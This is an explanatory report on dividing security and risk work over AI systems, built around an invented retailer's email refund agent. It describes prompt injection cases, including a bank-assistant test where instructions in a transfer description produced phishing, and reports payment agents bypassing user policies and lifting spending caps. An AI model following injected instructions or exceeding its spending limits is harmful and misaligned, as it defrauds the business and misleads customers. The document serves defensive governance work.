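# How organisations divide security and risk work over AI systems

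## Security teams, risk teams and the terms they use

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually divide the work of protecting those systems between two teams. The information security team, or security team, chooses and designs protective measures, often runs them, and watches for attacks. The risk team works out how much could still go wrong with those measures in place, questions other teams' estimates, and reports to senior management and the board. This arrangement and most of its vocabulary are older than modern AI.

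### What each team does in a week

A security team's work is mostly practical. Its analysts sort through alerts to find the few that matter, make sure software gets updated, decide who may use which systems, and respond to incidents. Its engineers review new systems before launch and attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. AI has added to this work. Oxford Economics' *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 650 chief information security officers (CISOs, the executives who run security teams), describes a job that now includes AI governance and secure software development. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divide the new work into securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and withstanding attacks that use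 AI.

A risk team spends more of its time on documents and meetings. Its staff interview the managers who run each activity and ask for the evidence behind their estimates. They also put those estimates on a common scale, because one division's "high" may be another's "moderate" (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025). In that NIST guide, *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, risk officers compare the remaining risk with the limits that leadership has set and work out whether the organisation needs to do more. They then take a proposal to senior management and carry its decision back to the managers concerned.

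The two teams usually answer to different bosses. In a 2026 survey by the research firm IANS, 64% of CISOs reported to an IT executive and 36% to someone outside IT, according to TechTarget's *Majority of CISOs now hold executive level titles IANS reports*. Only 5% reported to a chief risk officer, according to CSO Online's *It's time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026). Large companies increasingly treat security as a core business risk, while smaller ones tend to keep it inside IT, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISO Role Reaches "Inflexion Point" With Executive-Level Titles*. In a very small firm, one person may do both jobs. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) recommends that the chief risk officer, who heads the risk team, report to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. In most companies, then, the security team has to pass news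 of an attack from the IT department to another branch of management before the risk team can act on it.

The usual reason for separating security work from risk work is that people who build a control, meaning a protective measure, tend to overrate it. In *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) include overconfidence among the biases that distort risk work. They give the example of believing that "our users are too smart to fall for a phishing attack", and recommend a detailed and realistic analysis of how likely the threat is.

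Builders can also overestimate a control without being vain, because they test it against the attacks they had in mind when they designed it, and those are the attacks it is most likely to stop. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of defences for AI systems, two defences let through as little as 1% of attacks on a fixed test but more than 95% once attackers could adapt them.

Separating the teams also has drawbacks. Schuett collects complaints about the three lines model, in which one group runs an activity and manages its risks, a second supports and challenges that group, and internal audit checks both. Critics say that the people who are supposed to challenge a control often lack the skill to do it, and that they may not realise they see only what the builders choose to show them. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The case for separate teams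 rests mostly on reasoning and long practice.

### An invented retailer and its email agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages or making payments. Suppose a retailer runs an agent that reads customer emails and can issue refunds of up to $200 without anyone's approval. Most emails come from people with a broken kettle or a late parcel, but some come from fraudsters who include instructions to the agent, hoping it will pay them.

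That attack is called prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, so that the system follows the attacker. In *Explaining prompt injection*, Rijo (2026) traces the problem to the way a language model takes in text. The model receives the retailer's standing instructions and the customer's email as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and nothing in it marks which part carries authority. A human clerk who reads "the manager has approved this refund" in a customer's letter can see that the customer wrote it, but a model may treat the same sentence as if it came from the manager.

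The retailer is fictional, but attacks of this kind are real. On 26 October 2026 Sublime Security, an email security vendor, described an invoice fraud campaign that had added prompt injection aimed at AI email agents. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for prompt injection. Another security firm, Rein Security, reported a chain of flaws in a major retailer's AI shopping assistant that could let attackers bypass its security controls, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026). Security firms have a commercial interest in reporting threats, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a study that set AI attackers against AI defenders, came to a similar view: "Prompt injection is not solved."

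### The vocabulary

The two teams need nine terms to talk to each other. The definitions below are close to NIST's but somewhat stricter, and all the examples come from the retailer.

| Term | Meaning | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An event or circumstance that could harm the organisation | Fraudsters email hidden instructions to the agent |
| Vulnerability | A condition that lets a threat do harm | The agent's model cannot reliably tell a customer's text from an order |
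| Control | A technical or organisational measure that makes a harmful event less likely or less damaging | A refund above $200 waits for a person's approval |
| Inherent risk | The risk before any controls are counted | The fraud to expect if the agent could refund any sum, unchecked |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains once the controls, as they actually perform, are counted | The fraud that still gets through |
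| Risk appetite | The amount of risk that senior management or the board has said it will accept | The board's ceiling on losses from refund fraud |
| Risk owner | The manager who answers for a risk and has authority to accept it or pay to reduce it | The manager in charge of customer service |
| Risk register | The organisation's record of its known risks, with their ratings, responses and owners | An entry for refund fraud by email |
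| Risk acceptance | A recorded decision to proceed with a stated residual risk, for a stated time | The manager signs to run the agent until a set date at the estimated level of fraud |

The retailer can address its agent's vulnerabilities, but it has very little control over threats, such as the number of fraudsters who write to it. A risk can therefore grow while nothing inside the company changes. A threat need not involve malice, and the NIST guide includes natural disasters and human error as threats.

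Inherent risk is a slightly artificial idea, since almost every organisation already has some controls in place, so Quinn and colleagues mostly write about "current risk" in their guide. The older term is still useful because the difference between inherent and residual risk shows how much the organisation depends on its controls.

The words "as they actually perform" matter in the definition of residual risk because security measures can be in place and still differ widely in how well they work. One definition in NIST's *residual risk* entry covers the risk that remains after security measures "have been applied", but a filter that stops half of all prompt injections has been applied just as much as one that stops nearly all of them. Even when the security team correctly reports that the filter is running, the risk team still has to ask what share of injections it stops.

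NIST's *Acceptable Risk* entry treats residual risk as acceptable when it falls within the organisation's risk appetite and risk tolerance. Tolerance turns the broad statement of appetite into a specific limit. Quinn and colleagues' companion volume on estimation gives an example for a global retail firm. Its leaders want as little disruption as possible to customer-facing websites, and the matching tolerance lets regional managers permit outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers. The four-hour limit can be checked, unlike the general aim of keeping disruption as small as possible.

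In the NIST guide's sample risk register, the theft of a PC from the reception area is rated low, with a response of "accept", a cost of zero and a named owner. Ransomware that shuts down the financial systems is rated high, with a $3.7 million plan to reduce the risk, an owner and a backup owner. Under the guide, an accepted risk needs no further action except monitoring. Putting an expiry date on an acceptance is stricter, and it suits AI systems because the facts behind a decision can go out of date within months.

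At the retailer, the customer service manager owns the refund risk, rather than the security team or the risk team. The manager has this role because they benefit from quick refunds and can pay for tighter checks or switch off automatic refunds.

### Why AI systems strain the arrangement

A risk team can assess many ordinary controls largely by checking whether they are switched on, such as whether staff need a second factor to log in. Defences against prompt injection succeed at a rate that depends on the setting and on how long the attacker keeps trying. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. In a system where the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards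 and 57.1% with them.

Newer models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. But emails cost almost nothing to send, so a fraudster can send far more than 15. In *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026), Mick McNeil, who runs the agent platform company Deliverance AI, says that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection".

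Some controls do come closer to blocking attacks completely. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary program code checked the model's answers before users saw them. This result only partly applies to the retailer. The test was about protecting secrets, and a program can search an answer for a secret it already has, whereas a fraudulent refund of less than $200 looks exactly like an honest one. The retailer's cap limits the size of each loss but not the number of losses.

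The rate can also change without anyone at the retailer touching the system. Most companies require staff to file a change request before they alter a live system, and this prompts the security team to test again. If the supplier updates the model behind the agent, nobody at the retailer files a request. The update may well lower the rate. In Gray Swan's test, the attackers' success rate fell from 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5. But whether the rate rises or falls, the risk team's estimate is then out of date, and nobody has told the risk team. Safeguards around a model can change too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and a changelog entry two days later referred to the "initial version" of one set of safeguards.

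Agents also hold permissions that combine technical access with business authority, which companies used to separate without much thought. The security team handles a program's access to a database, while a manager decides whether a clerk can spend the company's money. Letting an agent issue refunds involves both decisions, and either side may assume that the other has thought it through. The limits on that authority also need care, because the retailer's $200 limit gives much less protection if the agent can raise it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models as payment agents, and nine of them bypassed policies set by the user and lifted spending caps.

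Finally, several departments can share responsibility for a single flaw. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test that their security company, Blue41, ran on the assistant of a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a customer €0.02 with instructions in the transfer description. When the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions, it could deliver a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. The flaw was both a security hole for the bank and a fraud risk for customers, who had good reason to trust the app.

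The same thing could happen at the retailer. A hidden instruction that makes the agent pay a fraudster is a security problem. One that makes it tell a customer that a recalled heater is safe is a safety problem, and one that makes it reject honest claims is a conduct problem, meaning unfair treatment of customers. If security, product safety and customer service each keep their own register, the same flaw may appear in all three as a minor entry, each with a different owner, with nobody assessing the combined risk.

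## Deciding who does what

Separating security work from risk work still leaves many jobs unassigned. Someone has to run the retailer's refund agent, someone has to attack it to test its defences, and someone has to formally accept responsibility for the fraud that still gets through. Two older schemes help assign these jobs. The three lines model, which the auditing profession publishes, sorts roles by how close they are to the risk. The US government's Risk Management Framework, a procedure for approving computer systems, is much more specific about who may sign what.

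### The three lines model

Nobody is sure where the three lines model came from. Schuett cites theories involving the military, sport and quality control, and dates the first explicit mention to around 2003. Regulators began recommending the model after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which exposed widespread risk management failures.

The familiar version of the three lines model is *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013), a position paper from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). According to CPA Québec's *Corporate Governance*, its three lines were operational management, risk management and compliance functions, and internal audit. The IIA (2020) revised the model and dropped "of defense" from the name, explaining that risk decisions are as much about seizing opportunities as about defence.

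In the revised Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the lines are roles, which need not match departments. The first line delivers products and services to customers and manages the risks involved. The second advises and challenges the first. The third is internal audit, which gives the board an independent opinion on the other two. All three lines work at the same time, despite the numbering.

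One team, or even one person, may hold both first-line and second-line roles. But the duty to manage a risk stays with the first line, however many specialists advise it. The retailer's customer service manager is still responsible for the refund risk after asking the risk team for an opinion.

The IIA also notes that second-line staff belong to management, and it describes their roles as "never fully independent from management", however the organisation is structured. Only internal audit has that independence, and it loses it for any activity it has recently run.

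### The roles in NIST's framework

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* is a 2018 guide for US federal agencies, though NIST says executives elsewhere can use its central idea, a formal decision to accept risk. It defines more than a dozen roles, four of which have most of the responsibility.

The system owner buys or builds a system, runs it, maintains it and retires it. At the retailer, the system owner is the engineering manager in charge of the agent. A control assessor tests whether the controls are correctly installed, work as intended and produce the desired outcome.

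Only the authorizing official can accept the risk, according to NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024), a summary of who does what at each step. The official is a senior manager who usually controls the system's budget or runs the business activity that depends on it, so at the retailer the customer service manager fits. The official can delegate most of the preparation. Unless the system is under continuous review, the official also sets the date the authorization ends.

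The risk executive (function) considers risk across the whole organisation. NIST adds the word "function" because a committee or an office can fill the role instead of one person. The role exists because authorizing officials may see only the risks in their own area. The customer service manager might reasonably accept a small amount of refund fraud without knowing that the delivery department has accepted a similar risk from another agent built on the same model, where the same attack may well work.

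The two schemes fit together roughly as follows.

| NIST role | Main duty | Nearest place in the three lines model | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System owner | Builds or buys the system, runs it and fixes its weaknesses | First line | The engineering manager in charge of the agent |
| Common control provider | Runs a protection that several systems share | First line | The security team, for the company's login system |
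| Control assessor | Tests whether the controls work | Second line, or an outside tester | Testers who did not build the controls |
| Authorizing official | Accepts the risk or refuses to | First line | The customer service manager |
| Risk executive (function) | Compares risks across the organisation | Second line | The risk team, under the chief risk officer |

The three lines model fits least well inside the first line, where a company could follow it faithfully while one manager builds an agent, runs it and accepts its risk. NIST rules this out by barring an authorizing official from owning the system they authorize or providing its shared controls. This is a good rule for the retailer to adopt, because an engineering manager who has spent six months on the agent is unlikely to be the first to say it isn't ready.

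The NIST crosswalk has no internal auditor, so none of its roles has the ongoing job of checking the risk executive. It also lists choosing the assessors as a possible duty of the system owner, although the authorizing official decides how independent they must be. An engineering manager who owns the system could choose a lenient assessor to meet a launch date, so the retailer would do better to let its risk team choose.

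### Where the security team belongs

The security team doesn't have an obvious place in either scheme. The IIA's list of second-line subjects includes information and technology security, which would put the team alongside compliance and quality assurance. Under NIST's framework, the security chief leads the selection of controls and advises the authorizing official on whether the risk is acceptable. The chief may also serve as a control assessor, and so could test controls they had chosen for a system before advising on whether its risk is acceptable.

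A company's lawyers raise the same problem. Schuett places the legal team in the first line if it is responsible for ensuring compliance, and in the second if it has no power to decide and only supports others, for example by writing legal opinions. Asking whether a team is responsible or only supports others also works quite well for placing security teams, and companies can answer in several ways.

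Suppose the retailer puts its security team in the first line. The team's engineers choose the filter for incoming email, design the check that holds refunds above $200 and watch for attacks. A technology risk team that took no part in this work questions their figures. The engineers, who know the controls best, can then change them quickly, but they don't make the final judgement on how well the controls work.

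This arrangement requires a second group of people who understand prompt injection well enough to argue with the engineers. Schuett suspects that even AI companies struggle to hire people who know both AI and risk management, and a retailer is unlikely to find it easier. Without such people, the risk team can only check whether the form is complete. The security team also shares budgets and deadlines with the people who want to launch the agent, which makes it harder for the team to insist on a delay.

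Alternatively, the security team can sit in the second line and set policy that engineers carry out. It might write a rule that no agent may change its own spending limit, and leave the engineering manager to enforce it. The security team then has no engineering work of its own to defend, the same rule applies to every agent in the company, and engineers can't treat security as another department's problem.

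Engineers can satisfy a policy on paper with a filter that nobody has tested. Someone also has to answer the filter's alerts, including at night. If the security team buys the filter, tunes it and handles its alerts, the team is running a control and has moved into the first line of defence without anyone deciding that it should.

A large company can split the team. The engineers and analysts who run controls sit with the technology department, while a smaller group that writes policy and runs tests sits with the risk team. The IIA's model permits this, and it gives the risk team, which does the judging, at least a few people who can mount a realistic attack.

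Keeping policy writers separate from operators takes work, though. When an attack gets through, the two groups can blame each other. If both report to the same security chief, every criticism of the operators goes to the person responsible for them. A company with four security staff can't sensibly divide the work this way.

For an AI agent, the first-line placement seems the best default. Attackers adapt and suppliers update their models, so someone has to keep adjusting the defences, which a policy can't do. This placement only works if the risk team can order its own tests. A risk team with no technical staff will get more from a split, or from hiring outside testers. The retailer in the example keeps its security team in the first line and pays for independent testing.

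### The security chief's boss

Most security chiefs report to an IT executive. NIST describes the same arrangement for federal agencies, where the security chief carries out the chief information officer's security duties. This keeps the security team close to the engineers and the budget. But it also means that a warning about the refund agent has to go through the executive whose department built the agent, and who probably has a launch date to meet.

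A security chief who reports to the chief risk officer can get bad news to the board by a shorter route. The IIA says that organisations may want, and regulators may require, the chief risk officer to report directly to the governing body. But if the security team still designs controls, this arrangement replaces one conflict of interest with another, because the chief risk officer manages both the people who build the controls and the people who should be challenging them.

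It makes more sense for a security chief's reporting line to depend on their work. One who builds and runs controls can reasonably report to the head of technology, if they also have a direct route to the board's risk committee. Under the IIA's model, a company can have as many reporting lines to the board as it wants. A security chief who mainly writes policy and tests other people's systems fits better under the chief risk officer.

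### The disagreement over AI companies

At companies that develop AI, the argument also applies to technical safety teams, whose researchers try to make models behave as intended. Schuett considers giving second-line duties to these teams and to ethics, policy and governance teams, but concludes that AI companies "should arguably avoid" doing so. The main reason is that members of these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, so a company would first have to persuade them that they were.

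By contrast, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the University of California, Berkeley, puts the research team in the first line, under the head of research, and the risk management team in the second. The second line can also include the legal and compliance, technical safety and security teams, and it reports to the board or the board's risk committee.

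Barrett and colleagues cite Schuett as their source for the three lines model but don't explain why they depart from Schuett's advice. Both hedge their positions, one with "arguably" and the other with "can". Schuett's objection is based on how safety teams saw themselves in 2022, which could change, and Schuett suggests workshops to help change it.

A better objection to the Berkeley list is that many safety and security staff build controls. A researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests has built a control, and shouldn't be the one to judge how often it fails. But leaving all technical staff out of the second line worsens the shortage of people with the skills to challenge the first line's work.

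Assigning people by task would settle most of this. Researchers who train the refusals belong in the first line, while colleagues who try to break those refusals can serve in the second if they did not help create them. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend, elsewhere in their guide, separating the management of AI development from the management of AI testing.

### What the critics say

The case against the three lines model comes largely from banking. Schuett reports that Arndorfer and Minto argued in 2015 that risk-takers in the first line often earn more by pursuing profit than by reducing risk, and that the second line is too close to them and picks up their attitudes. Two years earlier, according to IIA UK's *Risk management and internal audit*, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had concluded that the model failed partly because the boundaries between the lines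 were unclear and because the staff who brought in revenue had higher status than the staff who checked them.

The commission called for stricter separation, with distinct authority for internal control and personal responsibility for particular non-executive directors. The IIA's 2020 revision moved in the other direction by letting companies blend first-line and second-line roles. To address the worry about independence, the IIA says a company can let second-line leaders report directly to the board. That helps a chief risk officer who has a concern to raise more than it helps a junior risk analyst who has to tell a popular product manager that the launch must wait.

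Weak expertise is harder to fix by reassigning responsibilities, because it requires hiring or borrowing people with the right skills. Schuett's version of the second line includes technical specialists. In a small company, these specialists will probably come from outside.

Critics also complain that extra layers of checking give false comfort. Schuett quotes two of them, Davies and Zhivitskaya: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". At the retailer, the security team might let a weak filter pass because it expects the risk team to check it, while the risk team assumes that the security team would never have submitted a weak one. Organisations usually guard against this by making one named person responsible for each decision. For the same reason, Schuett advises against sharing ultimate responsibility for AI risk between executives, and against setting up a separate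 AI risk team where a general one already exists.

Direct access to records might stop the first line from choosing what the second line sees, but better relations between the teams won't. If the retailer's risk team can read the agent's refund records, it doesn't have to rely on the security team's monthly summary.

Schuett takes these criticisms seriously but doesn't think they justify abandoning the model. Critics of rival schemes with four or five lines object that they add complexity without clear improvement. The model also gives a company a systematic way to spot risks that nobody is managing, which is useful even if the checking is imperfect.

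### Popular, and largely untested

The model is widely used. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said that their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88% overall and 96% among financial institutions. Schuett, who reports both surveys, notes that the 75% excludes respondents who had never heard of the model. The respondents in both surveys were also internal auditors, who have a professional interest in the model because it gives them a line of their own.

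There are no good studies of whether the model reduces risk. The closest evidence in Schuett's December 2022 review concerned only internal audit. One study surveyed 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany and compared audited business units with unaudited ones in the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. This is encouraging, but the sample was small, and managers can perceive less risk for reasons that have little to do with the actual risk.

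A study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark linked closer adherence to first-line and second-line practices with better financial performance. The correlation concerns only financial performance, and it may exist because well-run companies are good at both.

Schuett also considers cruder evidence. The model did not prevent past scandals and crises, which counts slightly against it, though the companies involved may have implemented it badly. It is also popular, but this is only weak support because companies may just be copying one another. Better evidence is hard to get because researchers can't randomly assign companies to a management structure, and because the model is so flexible that two companies using it may have little in common. Schuett concludes that companies should focus less on whether the model works and more on how to make their own version work. This is sensible advice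 for a company that needs a structure soon, but it doesn't prove that the model works.

### Blame without authority

When roles are unclear, security chiefs could take the blame for AI incidents they had no power to prevent, according to TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026), which reports that experts want their authority to match their accountability. In *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield*, Erwin (2026) argues that responsibility and authority for security must line up across all the teams that manage risk. Erwin is the security chief of the cloud company Fastly, and so is partly arguing on behalf of the profession.

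Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports that between 15% and 19% of security chiefs in a survey said no executive owned AI governance at their companies. When nobody owns a risk, people tend to blame whoever has "security" in their job title. Hale (2026), in *The fallout from AI is being felt further across the business*, reports that chief information officers are also being blamed when AI goes wrong.

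A company can close the gap by giving the security chief either more authority or less responsibility. A veto over every AI launch would add authority, but it would also give a business decision to someone who will tend to say no, because they gain nothing from quick refunds and would bear much of the blame for fraud. NIST's approach is better here because the manager who wants the agent must also formally accept its risk.

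The consultancy Deloitte similarly recommends in its 2026 guidance that each significant use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner, plus a written record of who can approve or pause the system and whom they should consult and inform. The security chief should help define controls but should not become the default owner of the business outcome. Deloitte's survey of 662 senior technology leaders suggests that many would need persuading, since only 11% named legal, compliance and risk functions as critical to their objectives.

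Deloitte also calls security chiefs "risk leaders" who can help define the organisation's risk thresholds. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of its advice. If a security chief helps decide how much fraud is tolerable and also designs the controls that keep fraud below that level, they have an interest in a high threshold. The board should set the threshold, with advice from the risk team.

A security chief is still accountable for some failures. If the customer service manager raises the $200 limit against the security team's advice and fraudsters take advantage, the manager should answer for it. But the security chief should answer for it if the team claimed that its filter stopped nearly all attacks when it had never properly tested the filter.

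### Who does what at the retailer

At the retailer, the customer service manager is the system's business owner, the engineering manager is its technical owner, and the risk team provides oversight. The division below follows NIST in separating the person who runs a system from the person who accepts its risk, and it gives the risk team control over testing.

| Step | Proposes | Decides | Checks | Hears about it |
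|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the ceiling on losses from refund fraud | Risk team | Board | Internal audit | Customer service manager, security team |
| Set what the agent may do, such as refunds of up to $200 | Engineering manager and security team | Customer service manager | Risk team | Customer service staff |
| Choose the controls | Security team | Customer service manager | Risk team | Engineering manager |
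| Put the controls into the live system | Engineering manager | Security team | Independent testers | Customer service manager |
| Plan and run tests of the controls | Independent testers | Risk team | Internal audit | Security team, engineering manager, customer service manager |
| Estimate the residual risk | Security team | Risk team | Internal audit | Customer service manager |
| Accept the residual risk until a set date | Engineering manager | Customer service manager | Risk team | Security team, board |
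| Pause automatic refunds during an attack | Security team | Customer service manager, or the security analyst on duty if the manager is out of reach | Risk team, afterwards | Engineering manager, customer service staff |
| Decide whether an acceptance still stands after a new attack or a model update | Security team | Customer service manager | Risk team | Engineering manager, internal audit |

The customer service manager decides five of the nine steps and also benefits from quick refunds, which is the same conflict that troubled the critics of the banks. The board limits the damage by setting a ceiling on the residual risk the manager can accept. Anything above it has to go to senior management or the board. The risk team can't overrule the manager on a risk below the ceiling, but the chief risk officer can take a disagreement to the board's risk committee. The estimate of residual risk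 determines whether the manager has the authority to sign, so the risk team has the final say on the figure, even though the security team drafts it.

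## How the security team selects and designs controls

At the retailer, the security team proposes controls for the refund agent and the customer service manager decides whether to adopt them. To propose sensible controls, the team first has to know what the agent consists of, who might attack it, and which protections the company already has. The team has to list everything the agent can access itself, because no vendor sells such a list. Many vendors do sell filters, so a team can easily buy one without doing this work.

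### Listing what the agent can reach

The team starts with an inventory of the system's parts, data, permissions and suppliers. The main government guidance on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies divide an agent into a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows, and warn that each component gives attackers another way in.

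The retailer's agent consists of a model that a supplier hosts and updates, the customer service inbox, the order database, a payment tool that sends refunds, and the code that connects them. For each part, the team records what data it holds, what the agent may do with it and who supplies it. The inbox deserves the most attention because anyone can write to it.

Small suppliers are easy to miss. The agencies describe an imaginary organisation whose customer support agent uses a scheduling component from another company. The organisation grants broad access at startup without properly reviewing the component's privileges, so an attacker who takes over the component can reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. An inventory would reveal this fraud risk, which few people would expect from a scheduling tool.

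The inventory may also show that the company doesn't need an agent for some of the work. The agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should consider simplifying or dropping low-value processes instead of using agents for them. It is debatable whether refunds of up to $200 are low-risk, because a thousand of them would add up to a large loss. If many of the retailer's refunds are for late parcels, an ordinary program could check the courier's tracking data and pay those refunds without a language model.

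### Building the threat model

A threat model is a structured account of who might attack a system, how, and what they could reach. Teams rarely need to write one from scratch, because several organisations publish catalogues of attacks on AI systems.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks, gives each type of attack a code that other documents can cite. The US non-profit MITRE's ATLAS groups techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, which helps a team trace an attack from the first email to the loss. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a much shorter ranked list of risks for applications built on language models, and its 2025 edition puts prompt injection first. A team new to the subject could reasonably start with OWASP's list and use the other two to find what it leaves out.

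For each attack in the catalogue, the team asks whether anyone could carry it out against this system. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. The retailer doesn't train its model, so it can do little about poisoning except question its supplier. By contrast, an attacker needs only an email account to carry out prompt injection against the retailer's system.

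The team then describes each plausible attack in a sentence or two. The main entry at the retailer might read: "A fraudster with no inside knowledge emails hidden instructions to the agent and obtains refunds of up to $200 each, as often as the agent will pay." Another entry might cover a thief who steals the secret key the agent uses to log in to the payment tool. The Five Eyes agencies warn that such theft is easier when organisations share keys among several agents or never change them.

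The 2025 edition of NIST's catalogue will soon be out of date. NIST released a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026, and the public can comment on it until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft focuses on attacks on agents and adds a separate index of them. A team that used the 2025 edition should at least go through the new index.

A general catalogue also can't cover the retailer's own practices. If the company refunds cheap items without asking for them back, experienced fraudsters will know, and so will the clerks who process refunds. The security team should write the threat model with some of those clerks.

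### NIST's overlay method

Once the team has a list of attacks, it needs controls to counter them. Many organisations start with NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a very large general catalogue usually called SP 800-53. A companion volume lists separate starting sets of controls, called baselines, for systems whose failure would do low, moderate or high harm.

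Neither document was written with AI agents in mind. NIST is therefore preparing overlays, which are sets of changes that adapt the general catalogue to one kind of system. NIST (2026) explained the method in an annotated outline for a workshop in January.

The overlay's developers first take each attack in the 2025 catalogue and find the SP 800-53 controls that would prevent or limit it. For attacks that extract information about a model, for example, they find controls on monitoring and on data leaving the system.

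They then identify the controls an organisation should already have. For this step, NIST assumes that the AI system falls into the moderate category and that the organisation has put the whole moderate baseline in place. NIST asked reviewers whether this assumption was fair and said it might revise the assumption.

Finally, the developers tailor the controls to the system. They can change a control's wording, add guidance, or fill in a value that the general catalogue leaves open. The catalogue's vulnerability scanning control, for example, lets each organisation decide how often to scan. The outline suggests scanning when the system is deployed, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at regular intervals based on risk.

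The overlay can include controls that an organisation already has. The outline gives full entries for eleven controls, five of which are in the moderate baseline. NIST includes these because staff may not realise how a familiar control applies to a model. All eleven entries add guidance, but only one fills in an open value, and none changes the requirement.

This suggests that securing predictive AI mostly means applying familiar controls to new kinds of components. The Five Eyes agencies take a similar view of agents and advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks. But the outline is only a sample. NIST lists nearly 50 more controls that it might include, and asks whether AI systems need controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

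The outline is also about the wrong kind of AI for the retailer. It covers predictive systems, and its two examples are a model that forecasts machine breakdowns and one that screens job applicants. NIST plans a volume on agents, but it comes last in the proposed order of release.

NIST intended to publish drafts of the methodology and the predictive AI volume by the end of June 2026. In October the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, still listed only the January outline and a concept paper from August 2025. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

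On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), after an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The subject matter is the same, so "super intelligence" here includes systems such as a program that sorts job applications. NIST has not altered the earlier documents, so searches for them should use the old name.

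NIST doesn't require anyone to use the overlays. For now, the retailer can use the method to do its own mapping for prompt injection. The outline's list of possible additions is useful for this, since it includes checking a system's inputs, filtering its outputs, and making sure it fails safely.

### Least privilege, worked through

Control AC-6 in NIST's catalogue, called least privilege, says that every user and program should have only the access its job requires. In the January outline, NIST notes that AC-6 is already in the moderate baseline and applies throughout an AI system's life, and that a company may be able to enforce it through its existing system for logins and permissions.

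The guidance that follows extends the principle from people to "non-human identities", including AI agents. NIST suggests giving each automated service its own identity, restricting its account to specific data and computing resources, and expecting the permissions it needs to change over time. The entry also cites two attack codes, both for kinds of poisoning, which is reasonable for a predictive model that an organisation trains itself. The retailer's team would replace them with the code for prompt injection.

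To apply AC-6, the team goes through the agent's tasks and asks what each one requires.

| Task | Access the agent needs | Access the team removes |
|---|---|---|
| Read a complaint | The customer service inbox | Other staff mailboxes |
| Look up the order | The sender's own orders, to read only | Other customers' orders, and the ability to edit any order |
| Pay a refund | Requests of up to $200, paid to the card the customer used | The ability to raise the limit or choose another account |
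| Reply | Messages to the customer who wrote | Messages to anyone else |

Engineers should enforce these limits in the database and the payment tool. An instruction telling the agent never to refund more than $200 offers much less protection, as the spending-cap tests at Cornell Tech and Yale suggest.

The timing of permission checks also matters. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a decision that is no longer valid. The retailer's payment tool should therefore check permission for every refund as it happens.

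The agencies also describe an agent that installs software updates and has permission to write almost anywhere on the company's devices. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because it has permission to delete the logs even though the insider does not. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem. The table limits the agent to the sender's own orders for the same reason, because any customer could otherwise use the agent to look up other customers' orders.

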